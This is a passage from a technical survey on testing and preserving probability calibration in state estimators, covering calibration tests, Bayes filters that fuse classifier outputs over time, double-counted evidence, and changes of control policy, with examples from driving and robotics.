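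An artificial example shows where the difficulty comes from. Suppose that there are 100 states in 50 pairs, and that the estimator always gives 0.015 to one state in each pair and 0.005 to the other. There are 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) such beliefs, and all are equally common. Suppose also that a single coin toss for each belief has fixed the true frequencies that go with it. If the coin landed heads, the true frequency in every pair is 0.02 for the state given 0.015 and 0 for the other. If it landed tails, both frequencies are 0.01. Either way, the estimator is wrong, and the absolute differences between its belief and the true frequencies add up to 0.5.

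A tester who does not know the coin tosses can't detect the miscalibration until a belief occurs at least twice. The frequencies equal the belief when averaged over heads and tails, so a belief that occurs only once looks the same as it would if the estimator were calibrated. Tens of millions of moments will pass before any belief is likely to repeat, and each additional pair of states increases that number by about 40 percent.

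In real estimators, similar beliefs usually have similar errors, and practical tests rely on this. But with many states, hardly any two beliefs in a log are similar. Gopalan and colleagues show that a test still needs exponentially many samples even if it counts only errors that vary smoothly with the belief. Kernel tests have the same problem. A moderate sample is enough to estimate the kernel statistic well, but when similar beliefs are rare, the statistic's true value may be tiny even for an estimator with large errors.

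### Asking for less than full calibration

Each way around this barrier weakens the guarantee. Per-state calibration is easy to test, but Gopalan and colleagues show that it may not hold for sums of probabilities. If a classifier's probabilities for "cat" and "dog" are each calibrated, their sum may still be a poor estimate of how often the picture shows either animal. The same problem can arise when a car adds the probabilities of a pedestrian, a cyclist and an animal.

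Their alternative, projected smooth calibration, covers such sums. The tester chooses a weight between −1 and 1 for each state and reduces the belief to one number, the weighted sum of its probabilities. The definition requires that no smooth function of any such number predicts the residuals well. So for every set of states, the summed probability is close to that of some perfectly calibrated predictor. For a fixed tolerance α, the required samples and computing time grow polynomially with the number of states K, roughly as K to a power proportional to 1/α. Under standard assumptions about computational difficulty, no algorithm can make the computing time polynomial in both K and 1/α.

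This definition also fits the safety monitor, whose estimate M weights the belief by the table G. If the projected smooth error is small, M is close to calibrated as a prediction of G at the true state. This is an approximate form of the condition that repaired the monitor's theorem, and it holds for all tables G at once rather than just one.

Zhao and colleagues showed that decision calibration needs few samples, but finding violations can still require a lot of computation. Gopalan and colleagues prove that this search is as hard as a well-known learning problem, finding the best flat boundary between two classes in noisy data. An algorithm that does it in time polynomial in the number of states is therefore unlikely to exist.

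Bairaktari and Nguyen (2025), in *Sample-efficient Multiclass Calibration under ℓ_p Error*, combine the errors differently. For each bin of beliefs and each state, they multiply the gap by the bin's share of the moments, then raise these products to a power p, add them and take the p-th root. With p = 1 this is the ECE, and as p grows it approaches the largest single product. For every p above 1, they give an algorithm that recalibrates an existing predictor with polynomially many samples and barely increases its squared error. Ignoring constants and logarithms, reaching an error of 0.05 takes about 400 samples when the error is the largest product, 640,000 when p = 2 and a billion when p = 1.5.

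The saving comes from ignoring rare beliefs. If an estimator spreads its output evenly over 1,000 bins, the largest product of a bin's frequency and its error is at most 0.001, even if the belief in every bin is completely wrong. The measure with a large p is therefore a poor basis for a safety claim about an estimator with many different beliefs.

*Low-Degree Multicalibration* (2022) finds a similar gap for calibration within many groups. Its bounds on sample size grow exponentially with the number of labels for the full requirement, but only polynomially for a weakened one. *Smoothed Elicitation Complexity for Approximate Γ-calibration of Discrete Classification Tasks* (2026) calibrates only a summary of the distribution, so the number of bins grows exponentially with the number of values in the summary instead of the number of states. For a safety monitor with a fixed G, the summary is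 a single number.

The simplest option, from Vaicenavicius and colleagues, is to merge states before testing. For example, an engineer could combine 101 water levels into "nearly empty", "normal" and "nearly full" and test full calibration for these three. A fully calibrated estimator stays fully calibrated after any merging, so a failure shows that the original beliefs are miscalibrated. A pass does not rule out errors within the merged groups.

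### Measuring error by how much one can correct

An estimator's probabilities are miscalibrated if a tester can improve its score by adjusting them without looking at the sensor data again. The largest possible improvement in a proper score equals that score's calibration term. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, use this to measure calibration without bins. They fit an adjustment, called a recalibrator, on four fifths of the data and measure how much it lowers the loss on the remaining fifth. They repeat this for each fifth and average the results.

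The measured improvement is on average no larger than the true calibration error, because no recalibrator can beat the best possible one. A poor recalibrator can therefore only lower the estimate. Noise in the observed frequencies raises the ECE, however, because the ECE measures the gaps between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies on the same data used to compute those frequencies.

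Earlier methods of this kind could measure squared errors and Kullback–Leibler divergences but not the absolute gap that the ECE is meant to estimate. Berta and colleagues prove that no single proper score yields the absolute gap, so they let the score depend on the original prediction. With two states, the tester takes the outcome minus the stated probability for each held-out moment, keeps the sign if the recalibrator would raise the probability, and flips it if the recalibrator would lower it. The average of these values is the estimate of the ECE.

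Suppose an estimator assigns a probability of 0.8 when the true frequency is 0.6. A recalibrator that lowers the probability, whether to 0.79 or to 0.3, gives an average of 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, which is the correct gap. The recalibrator only has to move the probability in the right direction. It is most likely to move it in the wrong direction where the gap is small, and a mistake there has little effect on the average.

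Berta and colleagues compared V-ECE with other methods on simulated labels, so that the true error was known. They took the predictions of 176 two-class and 168 multiclass classifiers on tabular data, with up to 26 classes. For each classifier, they fitted a separate model that maps predictions to frequencies, treated this model as the truth and drew new labels from it. With more than two classes, V-ECE was the most accurate of five methods for all three kinds of error. It overestimated the error on 5 to 10 percent of the datasets, compared with 99 percent for the existing kernel method.

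With two classes, the advantage was smaller. For the absolute gap, the standard version of V-ECE did no better than an ordinary ECE with 15 bins of equal size, and a version with a simpler recalibrator did slightly better than both. Most methods that measure the error on the data used for fitting overestimated it on 69 to 98 percent of the datasets. An engineer with a two-state estimator and a few thousand independent moments therefore loses little by using equal-sized bins, as long as the test accounts for the upward bias.

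V-ECE typically recovered 84 percent of the true absolute gap with two classes and 72 percent with more. For squared errors, it recovered only 37 and 30 percent. These shares may differ for a perception system that uses images, because the classifiers use tabular data and the "true" frequencies come from a fitted model. The more important limitation for safety is that V-ECE gives a lower bound, which can show that an estimator is at least this badly calibrated, while a safety argument needs an upper bound. For the coin-toss estimator above, V-ECE would be near zero because no recalibrator could learn the pattern from a feasible sample.

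The method can also separate overconfidence from underconfidence. With two states, these add up to the absolute gap, and V-ECE estimates each with the same recalibrator. For a monitor that must never overstate safety, a tester can similarly measure how much it overestimates the probability of "safe".

### Testing the tests

Simulated worlds with known probabilities provide another way to check the measuring tools. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses three such worlds, in which models read short memos and predict whether a submitted paper will be accepted, whether an AI system has hidden a secret in a file name, or whether a company will default. Each world fixes the probabilities of all the underlying factors and hides some of the factors from the model. Adding up the probabilities of all the hidden cases that fit a memo gives the exact probability of the outcome.

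The researchers used two of these worlds to test an estimate of multicalibration error, which measures miscalibration within many overlapping groups. They divided the cases into about 50 groups and ten probability bins, computed the gap for each combination of group and bin, weighted each gap by that combination's share of all cases, and took the largest result. The true probabilities have zero error by this measure, but their estimated error was positive at every sample size in both worlds because the largest of about 500 noisy absolute values is never zero in practice.

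The estimates approached the correct values as the samples grew, and the measure still ranked a fitted model well above one that always reports the base rate. However, a perfect estimator does not score zero, so a positive value does not show miscalibration until the tester knows what values chance would produce. As with the ECE, the tester can estimate those values by drawing artificial outcomes from the stated probabilities.

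Dai and colleagues also use the exact probabilities for a stricter comparison. For each case, they compute the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's probability and the true one, without any sampled outcomes. If the divergence averages 0.02, the weighted gap in any group and bin is at most 0.1. A similar comparison would be possible in a simulated system with known sensor noise, such as the water tanks, wherever one can compute the exact probability of each state, but never with recorded road data.

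### Moments from the same run

All these tests assume that the moments are independent, and for state estimators they usually aren't. If a camera mistakes a shadow for a vehicle in one frame, it will probably do so in the next. Suppose that a log has N moments from runs of m moments each, and that the calibration errors at any two moments of a run have a correlation of ρ. For estimating a frequency, the log is then worth only

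N / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

independent moments. The water-tank experiment had 25,000 time steps from 500 runs of 50. With a correlation of 0.5, these would be worth 25,000 / 25.5, or about 980. The standard error of a frequency near 0.5 would be 0.016 instead of 0.003, and the gaps produced by chance would be five times as large as a naive calculation suggests.

Correlation reduces the effective sample size less if it fades as steps get further apart. If it is 0.5 between neighbouring steps and halves with each further step, the same log is equivalent to about 8,000 independent steps. But if it is 0.5 between every pair of steps in a run, the run is equivalent to at most two independent steps, however long it lasts, so only more runs will help.

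Testers can allow for unknown correlation between the steps of a run by resampling whole runs. From a log of 500 runs, they draw 500 at random with replacement, so some runs appear more than once and others not at all. They keep each run's steps together and recompute the ECE. The spread over many repetitions shows how uncertain the result is. The average is less useful, because the duplicated runs add noise, which inflates the ECE further.

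Correlation between moments in the same run also affects other methods. The test that draws each moment's state separately from its belief will reject calibrated estimators too often, because its artificial logs lack the correlation of the real one. The simplest remedy is to keep one randomly chosen moment from each run. In a kernel test, one can leave out pairs of moments from the same run. For V-ECE, all moments from a run must be in the same part of the data. Otherwise the recalibrator may learn a run's particular errors from some of its moments and predict them in others, and the estimate is no longer a lower bound.

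### Rare and dangerous states

The states that matter most for safety are often the ones with the least data. If the estimator gives "person" a low probability at n independent moments and no person is present at any of them, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the true frequency is about 3/n. Showing that the frequency is below the braking threshold of 0.02 therefore takes about 150 such moments, and showing that it is below 0.0001 takes about 30,000. If a person is present at even one of them, more moments are needed.

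Adding more scenes with people to the test data distorts the frequencies. Suppose a calibrated estimator gives "person" a probability of 0.1 at 100 moments, and a person is there at 10 of them. If the test set includes scenes with people ten times as often as other scenes, it will contain 100 moments with a person for every 90 without. The frequency rises from 10 to 53 percent, and the calibrated estimator looks badly underconfident. The tester can correct this by weighting each moment in inverse proportion to its chance of inclusion.

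Choosing moments by the estimator's beliefs causes no such distortion, because it meets Dawid's condition that the choice must not depend on the outcome. A tester who can't label every moment can label all those where the estimator gave "person" a probability between 0.01 and 0.2, and only a small sample of the rest. Overall averages such as the ECE again need weights to correct for the uneven sampling.

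### Averages over many states

Averaging over many states can make a large calibration error look small. For any one belief, the absolute differences between the stated probabilities and the true frequencies add up to at most 2, because each set sums to 1. With K states, the average difference per state is therefore at most 2/K. Grouping moments by the probability of one state at a time can only reduce this average. Sampling noise cannot push it above 2/K, because observed frequencies also sum to 1.

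The calibration gap averaged over the 101 water levels can be at most 0.0198. An estimator that was always certain of one level and always wrong would reach that value, yet most readers would take it for a good result. If the 0.00656 that Cleaveland and colleagues report for their water-tank estimator is an average over levels, it is a third of the maximum. The gaps would then add up to 0.66 across all levels, more than ten times the median of 0.057 for the multiclass classifiers in the V-ECE benchmark.

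The paper does not state how it combined the levels, so the figure of 0.00656 may be something else. A Bayes filter with a correct model of the tanks should do far better than a third of the worst possible error, which suggests a different calculation or a large contribution from chance. Without knowing how the figure was calculated, we cannot use it to support the claim of good calibration. Adding the gaps over all states instead of averaging them would remove the ambiguity, and a separate figure for the levels near 0 and 100 would show whether the estimator is calibrated where the tanks can fail.

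## When does an estimator that combines observations over time stay calibrated?

A single camera frame may not show whether a dark patch ahead is a shadow or a tyre, but a second of video often does. State estimators therefore combine observations over time, most often with a Bayes filter. A Bayes filter is fully calibrated if its models of the system and the sensors are correct. It can lose this calibration when connected to a learned perception model, even if that model is fully calibrated on single images.

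### The two steps of a Bayes filter

A Bayes filter starts from an initial belief and uses two models. The transition model T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that the system moves from state s to state s′ after action a. The observation model O(z | s) gives the probability of observation z in state s. For a fixed observation z, O(z | s) is the likelihood of state s.

Arcieri, Papakonstantinou and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Belief Markov Models for POMDP Inference*, separate the filter into two operations. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a model of decisions in which the state is hidden.) The prediction step carries the old belief forward in time:

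b̃(s′) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) · b(s), summed over all states s.

The update step then takes in the new observation z:

b′(s′) = O(z | s′) · b̃(s′) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the new probabilities sum to 1.

Suppose the belief gives "blocked" a probability of 0.1. A blocked lane stays blocked for another step with probability 0.91, and a clear lane becomes blocked with probability 0.01, so the predicted probability of "blocked" at the next step is 0.1 × 0.91 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.1. A radar then returns an echo, which it does 80 percent of the time when the lane is blocked and 10 percent of the time when it is clear. This raises the probability to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.09) = 0.47. In the following step, the prediction lowers it to 0.43 because the obstacle may have gone, and a second echo raises it to 0.86.

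### Why correct models give full calibration

Let h be the history of all observations and actions so far. If the models are correct and the initial belief matches the real starting frequencies, the filter's belief is exactly P( x = s | h ), the probability of each state given that history. This holds at the start because of the initial belief, and each later step preserves it because the prediction step applies the law of total probability and the update step applies Bayes' theorem.

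Full calibration follows from the recipe of Vaicenavicius and colleagues, with the whole history as the function h. Averaging over all the histories that lead to the same belief q gives

P( x = s | b = q ) = E[ P( x = s | h ) | b = q ] = E[ q(s) | b = q ] = q(s).

The argument also covers moments that the system picks for itself. If a robot keeps looking at an object until its belief is high enough and then stops, the decision to stop depends only on the history. The beliefs at which it stops are therefore calibrated too. (Dawid's 1982 theorem concerns the related case of one long sequence of forecasts.)

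The induction relies on two independence assumptions. Given the current state, a new observation must not depend on earlier observations, and given the current state and action, the next state must not depend on anything earlier. *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty based on a recursive Bayesian filtering approach* (Kılınç, Kleikamp and Viti, 2026) states both assumptions for a filter that predicts whether a highway driver will keep to the lane or change to the left or right. It adds that the assumptions will probably hold only approximately. The hidden state is what the driver will do over the next one to six seconds, but the car's present speed and position also depend on where it was a moment ago.

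When an observation is missing, the filter can skip the update and rely on its prediction. It stays calibrated as long as the gap carries no information about the state. Kılınç and colleagues simulate gaps of this kind, in which data about a neighbouring vehicle disappear for a second on average. But if a lorry in the next lane hides the vehicle, the gap is evidence about the state, and a filter that ignores it may be miscalibrated.

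### Turning a classifier's output into a likelihood

An observation model for a camera would have to give the probability of every possible image in every state, which nobody can write down. A learned perception model provides the reverse, f(s | z), the probability of each state given the image. Even in the ideal case, this is the right probability only for the mix of states in the training data. If π(s) is the share of training images that show state s, Bayes' theorem gives

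O(z | s) = f(s | z) · P(z) / π(s).

The factor P(z), the overall probability of the image, is the same for every state and disappears when the filter rescales its result. The update becomes

b′(s) ∝ b̃(s) · f(s | z) / π(s),

where ∝ means that one rescales the right-hand side to sum to 1.

Speech recognition systems used this conversion long before robots did. *Information Theoretic Analysis of DNN-HMM Acoustic Modeling* (2017) describes the standard design, in which a neural network outputs a probability for each speech sound and the system divides that probability by how often the sound occurs in the training data.

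The division matters most when some states are more common than others. Suppose 10 percent of the training images show a blocked lane, the filter's current probability of "blocked" is also 0.1, and the network outputs 0.8 for a new image. The update gives 0.1 × 0.8 / 0.1 = 0.8 for "blocked" and 0.9 × 0.2 / 0.9 = 0.2 for "clear". These sum to 1, so the new probability of "blocked" is 0.8. This is correct because the filter's current probability contains only the base rate, which the network's output already reflects. Without the division, the products are 0.08 and 0.18, and the new probability is 0.08 / 0.26 = 0.31 because the low base rate of blocked lanes is counted twice.

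If both states had been equally common in the training set, 0.31 would have been correct. Interpreting an output requires knowing these training frequencies. An output of 0.8 means that the image is 4 times as likely with a blocked lane as with a clear one if the training set was balanced, but 36 times as likely if only a tenth of it showed blocked lanes.

Some systems use a classifier's output directly as a likelihood, without dividing it by the class frequencies in the training data, as Li and Guivant (2020) do in *Efficient and accurate object detection with simultaneous classification and tracking*. This is correct only if all classes were equally common in training. Kılınç and colleagues do divide, but they train their classifier on balanced data, so the division has no effect.

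If engineers recalibrate the network after training, they should divide its outputs by the state frequencies in the recalibration data, not the training data. A network trained on a balanced set and then recalibrated on ordinary traffic outputs probabilities that reflect how common each state is in ordinary traffic. The division corrects only for a change in how common the states are. If blocked lanes look different at night from how they looked in training, the likelihood will still be wrong after the division.

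### The output as an observation

No real network outputs the exact probability of each state given every detail of the image, but the filter does not need it to. One can treat the network's output q, the whole list of probabilities, as the observation in place of the image. The likelihood of this observation is

P( f = q | s ) = P( s | f = q ) · P( f = q ) / π(s).

If the network is fully calibrated under the frequencies π, then P( s | f = q ) = q(s), and the likelihood is proportional to q(s) / π(s), which is what the filter computes. The resulting belief is the probability of each state given the history of outputs. It is also fully calibrated, but less informative than a belief based on the images.

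The converse also holds. If dividing by π gives the right likelihoods for an output q, then q(s) is proportional to P( s | f = q ). Both sum to 1 over s, so they are equal. A filter can therefore use the output in this way exactly when the estimator is fully calibrated.

Per-state calibration of the network is not enough to keep the filter calibrated. In the six-belief table, all three states are equally common overall, so dividing by their overall frequencies has no effect. Suppose the filter predicts (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) for clear, vehicle and person, and the network outputs belief A, (0.1, 0.3, 0.6). The filter's new probability of "clear" is 0.08 / 0.17 = 0.47. The true frequencies behind belief A are (0.2, 0.2, 0.6), so the correct value is 0.16 / 0.24 = 0.67. Fusing this one image has doubled the error in the probability of "clear", from 0.1 to about 0.2.

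An engineer with a miscalibrated network can measure the likelihoods instead. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) does this in a two-state filter that estimates, while a language model is still reasoning, whether it will reach a correct answer. The method sorts a score into bins and uses separate calibration data to count how often each bin occurs in each state. In the lane example, suppose the network's output for "blocked" exceeds 0.7 at 60 percent of moments with an obstacle and at 2 percent of moments without one. An output above 0.7 is then 30 times as likely with an obstacle as without one, even if the network is miscalibrated. The method ignores differences between outputs in the same bin and needs enough labelled moments for every combination of bin and state.

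### Near-identical frames

A filter can be badly miscalibrated even when its network is fully calibrated, because successive frames are rarely independent. Suppose that both states are equally common, the state does not change, and the network gives "blocked" a probability of 0.8 in each of five successive frames. A filter that treats the frames as independent multiplies the odds by 4 for each frame and reaches 4⁵ = 1,024 to 1, or a probability of 0.999. But if the frames are nearly identical, the last four add nothing to the first, and the lane is blocked in only 80 percent of such cases. The filter is then wrong 20 percent of the time, although its output implies an error rate of about 0.1 percent.

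The consequences are worse when the network gives "clear" the higher probability. If it gives "blocked" a probability of 0.2 in five identical frames, the filter's probability falls to 0.001, far below the braking threshold of 0.02. The car drives on because the expected loss calculated from the filter's probability is only 0.05, but the actual average loss is 50 × 0.2 = 10, ten times the loss of braking.

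The prediction step does little to prevent overconfidence. If the lane switches between clear and blocked with a probability of 0.01 per frame, each prediction pulls the belief slightly back towards 0.5. But if every output is 0.8, the filter's belief still converges to 0.997.

Frames need not be identical for this to happen. Suppose that in one scene in ten, a reflection, say, makes the network favour the wrong state in every frame, and that in the other scenes it errs independently in one frame in nine. Its error rate per frame is 0.1 + 0.9 / 9 = 0.2, as before. When five frames agree, they are right with probability 0.83. When ten agree, the probability falls to 0.73, because ten frames without a random error make it more likely that the scene is one where the network is always wrong. A filter that assumes independence would give 0.999999 for the same ten frames.

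*Bayesian Evidence Accumulation for Graph-Based Learning in Dynamic Data-Driven Applications Systems* (2026) describes the same effect in a classifier that collects observations until it is confident enough to stop. When observations cover overlapping regions, the classifier counts part of the evidence twice, so it becomes confident too quickly and may stop too early. Stopping at high confidence would be harmless with a correct filter, but here the classifier may make its final decision while overconfident.

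### Removing or discounting repeated evidence

Li and Guivant fuse only frames that differ enough from one another. Their system tracks objects in laser scanner point clouds and classifies each as a car, a pedestrian, a cyclist or background. It treats a new frame as independent only if the number of points on the object has changed by more than a chosen fraction since the last frame it used. Otherwise it skips the frame, which also saves computation.

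This was tested on recorded street scenes, with the classifier's training cut short to leave room for improvement. With perfect tracking, average precision, a summary of detection accuracy, rose from 54.4 to 79.3 percent for pedestrians and from 92.2 to 97.4 percent for cars. With a real tracker, it rose from 57.5 to 73.0 percent for pedestrians. The best threshold was a change of 16 percent for pedestrians and 22 percent for cyclists.

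These results are evidence that fusion improves accuracy, but not that the fused probabilities are calibrated. Li and Guivant chose the threshold based on accuracy, and two views can share an error even if they have different numbers of points. For example, a pedestrian with an umbrella may look unlike the training examples from every side.

An older remedy from speech recognition keeps every frame but gives each one less weight. *Calibration of Phone Likelihoods in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2016) explains that modelling the correlation between frames properly would be very hard, so engineers divide the logarithm of the likelihood by a constant. With a constant of 5, the five frames above multiply the odds by 4 in total instead of 1,024, which gives the correct probability of 0.8. But five independent frames would also give 0.8, when the right answer is 0.999. The same constant therefore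 can't be right both for a parked car filming the same scene and for a moving car whose view changes with every frame.

One can also leave the filter unchanged and recalibrate its final belief, using labelled runs in which the filter operated as it will in use. If states given a probability of 0.999 are correct 80 percent of the time, the system reports 0.8. The corrected number should go to the planner but not back into the filter, because updating it with the next frame would produce a belief that needs a different correction. Recalibration can restore calibration, but it can't recover information missing from the filter's final belief. If the filter gives 0.999 both after five identical frames and after five independent ones, the recalibrated belief is the same in both cases.

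### Modelling the classifier's noise

The ordinary filter also assumes that the classifier is equally reliable for every class, although some objects are much harder to recognize than others. *Hierarchical Bayesian Noise Inference for Robust Real-time Probabilistic Object Classification* (Omidshafiei, Lopez and colleagues, 2016) describes a filter that estimates a noise level for each class from the classifier's unlabelled outputs. It assumes that outputs cluster near certainty for easy classes and scatter widely for hard ones, so widely scattered outputs are evidence for a hard class. In the paper's example, four outputs average exactly one third for each of three classes, yet this filter correctly favours the class whose outputs are usually the most scattered.

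In simulation, the paper's filter identified the object in every trial with ten observations. The other methods, including the ordinary Bayes filter, needed four to five times as many to do the same.

They also tested it on a small flying robot that had to distinguish three kinds of vehicle. The classifier had been trained on well-lit pictures, and the researchers then changed the lighting and the background. For one of the vehicles, the raw outputs were almost equal across the three classes. The ordinary filter accumulated small differences in favour of the wrong class until it gave that class a probability close to one. Its estimate hardly changed when better light later made the raw outputs favour the right class. The new filter identified the vehicle after seven frames. It corrects the likelihoods, but it still treats frames as independent once the class is known, so it doesn't account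 for frames that repeat the same evidence.

*Classification Filtering* (Bayram, 2025) treats each classifier output as a noisy reading of a slowly changing list of probabilities, and estimates that list instead of multiplying evidence. Five outputs of 0.8 therefore leave the estimate close to 0.8. The filter also reduces the weight of old outputs at each step and lets the user give weaker classifiers less weight.

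Bayram tested a filter that combines classifier outputs over time, using wearable-sensor data on six activities. A small network classified the activity every five seconds and a larger one every minute. Accuracy was 77.2 percent without filtering, 80.9 percent with a running average, 82.6 percent with the filter, and 85.2 percent when the small network had half the weight of the large one. The filter suits repetitive data, but it is underconfident when each output adds new evidence about the same state.

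Robots that build maps can measure how reliable a source is while they work. In *Belief Consistency Between Foundation-Model Evidence and Geometric Perception in Persistent Robotic Maps* (2026), a robot compares reports from a general-purpose AI model with readings from its own geometric sensors wherever both apply. It then weights each new report by how reliable the model has been for that class of object. For classes with few comparisons, the weight depends more on the model's overall reliability.

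### Discarding or down-weighting uncertain outputs

A perception model may be reliable on most images and poor on a few, such as those with snow on the lens. Schäfers, Krale and colleagues (2026), in *Perception-Based Beliefs for POMDPs with Visual Observations*, build a filter that relies less on the camera when the network seems unsure. Their example is a car at an intersection that must identify the colour of a traffic light with a camera and listen for an ambulance with a microphone. The update is

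b′(s) ∝ f(s | image) · O(other readings | s) · b̃(s),

provided that, given the state, the image is independent of the other readings.

The formula doesn't divide by π(s) because Schäfers and colleagues assume that all visual states are equally common. Under this assumption, they prove that the update is exact if the classifier gives the true probability of each state. In the example with a base rate of 0.1, their update would give 0.31 instead of 0.8. They also justify the formula as a way to pool two estimates, one from the past and one from the image. That justification also depends on equal frequencies, since the output of a classifier trained on unequal frequencies already includes the base rate.

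The filter measures the network's uncertainty u on a scale from 0 to 1. The simplest measure is 1 minus the highest probability. The one used in most of the tests runs the network several times with random parts switched off and compares the results. There are two ways to act on u:

- The threshold version discards the output if u exceeds a limit, usually 0.1, and replaces it with equal probabilities for all states. An output of this kind has no effect on the belief, so the filter falls back on its prediction and the other sensors.
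- The weighted version uses u · (equal probabilities) + (1 − u) · f if u is below 0.5, and discards the output otherwise.

The researchers had first adjusted the networks' probabilities with temperature scaling, a simple recalibration method. They tested the filter together with a planning algorithm on the intersection and on a grid where each cell shows photographs of one kind of flower. There, the agent must work out where it is, pick a certain flower and avoid poisonous ones. The table gives the average reward (higher is better).

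| Use of the images | Intersection | Flower grid |
|---|---|---|
| Visual state known exactly | −3.32 | 57.8 |
| Filter, outputs unchanged | −3.57 | 56.6 |
| Filter, outputs weighted by uncertainty | −4.11 | 56.5 |
| Filter, uncertain outputs discarded | −4.47 | 52.3 |
| Latest image only | −3.41 | 45.1 |
| No images | −15.4 | 24.3 |

Combining observations helped in the grid, where the classifier was the least accurate and the filter could correct many errors using its estimate of where the agent had just been. At the intersection, a single image was usually enough. With clean images, discarding uncertain outputs only lost information.

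The researchers then corrupted some of the images with random black and white pixels, either until the classifier was right only about 40 percent of the time or until none of the original picture remained. The threshold version did better than a planner without a camera in all of these tests. At the intersection, low thresholds helped when many images were corrupted. But all versions of the filter got worse there than elsewhere, because the network often gave wrong answers with high confidence, and no uncertainty measure could detect them. In the flower grid, discarding outputs made results worse even with noise, because a network that is unsure between three flowers out of 25 still provides a lot of information.

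These tests do not cover repeated evidence, because each new traffic light or flower image is drawn at random from the pictures for the current state, which makes the frames independent by design. Down-weighting would not solve the problem of repeated evidence. If u is 0.2, weighting turns an output of 0.8 into 0.74, but five identical frames still raise the belief to 0.995.

Adding a poor source of observations can make a filter perform worse. *Language as a Sensor* (2026) combines verbal descriptions of an object's location with camera observations. When general-purpose AI models interpreted the descriptions overconfidently, the filter's belief about the location became less accurate than if it had ignored language. The filter could not recover once its belief had excluded the true location.

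### Errors in the transition model

A filter can also lose calibration in the prediction step. Suppose a van hides a lane that was clear when last observed. In the filter's transition model, an obstacle appears with probability 0.001 per step and then stays, but the true probability of appearing is 0.005. After 20 steps without a view of the lane, the filter's probability of an obstacle is 0.0198, while the true frequency is 0.095. Because 0.0198 is just under the braking threshold, the car drives on, with an average loss of about 4.8, compared with 1 for braking. Frequent, informative images would keep this error small, so a wrong transition model matters most when the sensors provide little information.

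Setting a small probability to zero is especially dangerous. Junges and colleagues describe a program that rounds a state's probability of 1/4 down to zero to save memory. The next observation is possible only from that state, so the program assigns zero probability to something that has just happened. They show that the error in the resulting risk estimate has no limit.

A cautious alternative is to treat the probabilities as uncertain. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* uses interval hidden Markov models, which give a range for each transition probability, and the monitor reports the highest risk under any model within these ranges. Although there are infinitely many such models, this risk can be computed in polynomial time, because the computation reduces to a model-checking problem on a copy of the model for each time step.

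If the true model is within the ranges, the reported risk is never lower than the true risk given the observations, but it may be far too high.

The ranges come from simulated runs in which the true states are known. Each range starts almost as wide as possible and narrows as data arrive. Suppose a range starts at 0.01 to 0.99 with the weight of 10 earlier samples, and the system then moves from state i to state j in 20 of 100 cases. The new lower limit is (10 × 0.01 + 20) / 110 = 0.18, and the new upper limit is (10 × 0.99 + 20) / 110 = 0.27. To reduce the data needed, the method searches for observation sequences whose lowest and highest possible risks are far apart and simulates more runs near them.

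The ranges converge to the true probabilities with unlimited data, but they are not confidence intervals. In the example, an ordinary 95 percent interval would run from about 0.13 to 0.29. With 2,000 of 10,000 cases in a single batch, the learned range would be 0.1998 to 0.2008. The standard error is 0.004, so this range would probably exclude the true value. The guarantee therefore depends on a condition that the learning method does not ensure for any finite amount of data.

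The interval monitor was still cautious in the experiments. In a simulation where one robot tracks another, it almost never understated the risk, while a monitor with ordinary estimated probabilities did so for almost half of the observation sequences, though usually by little. The difference was greatest in a system with regions that the training runs rarely reached, where the ordinary monitor sometimes rated very dangerous situations as low-risk. However, the interval monitor did understate the risk in a version of Snakes and Ladders from which the researchers had removed some state variables. With the largest models, of aircraft landing near ground traffic, all the monitors' outputs were far from the correct risks. In one test, an interval estimate took about 20 milliseconds, compared with 1.8 for the ordinary monitor.

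### Calibration under a different control policy

A control policy is the rule by which a system chooses its actions. A filter with correct models stays calibrated under any policy that uses only the history. The joint probability of a history and a state is a product of transition probabilities, observation probabilities and the policy's probabilities for its actions. The policy's probabilities depend only on the history, so they cancel when one computes the probability of each state given that history. A new policy therefore changes how often each belief occurs, but each belief still gives the correct probabilities of the states.

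A learned perception model lacks this protection because it is usually calibrated only on average over the images that one policy produced. A new controller can change the mix of images, as more night driving did in the earlier fleet example. If the new controller usually changes lanes before getting close to a parked van, distant views of the van become more common. A model that underestimates the danger at a distance and overestimates it up close will then underestimate it on average, even though the network and the road have not changed.

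The transition model can also go out of date if it omits the action. Suppose a person in the lane has a 50 percent chance of stepping aside each second if the car slows down, but only a 20 percent chance if it does not. If a filter learned its transition model from a car that always slows, then after two seconds without a view of the person, it will give a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 that they are still there. With a controller that keeps the car at the same speed, the true frequency is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The remedy is to make the action an input to the model and collect data for each action.

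Actions can also be evidence about the state. If a human safety driver brakes after seeing a child whom the camera has missed, the braking is evidence of an obstacle, and a filter that treats it only as a command will be overconfident that the lane is clear. The cancellation above fails because the driver's choice depends on information that isn't in the filter's history.

Other people and machines have policies too, and the filter may not be given them. Junges and colleagues consider a landing aircraft that tracks a vehicle near the runway. After the same three sensor readings, the probability that the vehicle has reached the far side and the aircraft has reached the last zone is 0.999 under one assumption about their behaviour and 0.971 under another. Neither can be called correct without knowing the actual behaviour, so a cautious monitor has to account for both. *Neural Bayesian Filtering*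 (2025) trains a neural network to represent the beliefs that arise under many policies. The filter must be given the policy in force and the rules of the environment.

Engineers who replace a controller should therefore test calibration again, on runs with the new one. They can reuse old logs only if the old controller sometimes took the actions that the new one takes. To do so, they weight each run by the probability of its actions under the new controller divided by their probability under the old one. These weights quickly become extreme as runs get longer. If the new controller takes an action with probability 0.9 where the old one took it with probability 0.3, the weight is 3 after one step and 59,049 after ten such steps, so a few runs may determine the result.

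## Are learned perception models calibrated, and can they be made so?

A Bayes filter that uses a neural network's outputs stays calibrated only if the network is calibrated, and many networks are not calibrated after training. Some are overconfident and others underconfident, depending on the architecture, the training method and the images. A simple adjustment based on held-out labelled data usually removes most of the calibration error in the highest probability, as long as conditions stay the same. The adjustment does less for the other probabilities, may fail in fog or at night, and cannot recover objects that the network missed.

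### Why training does not guarantee calibration

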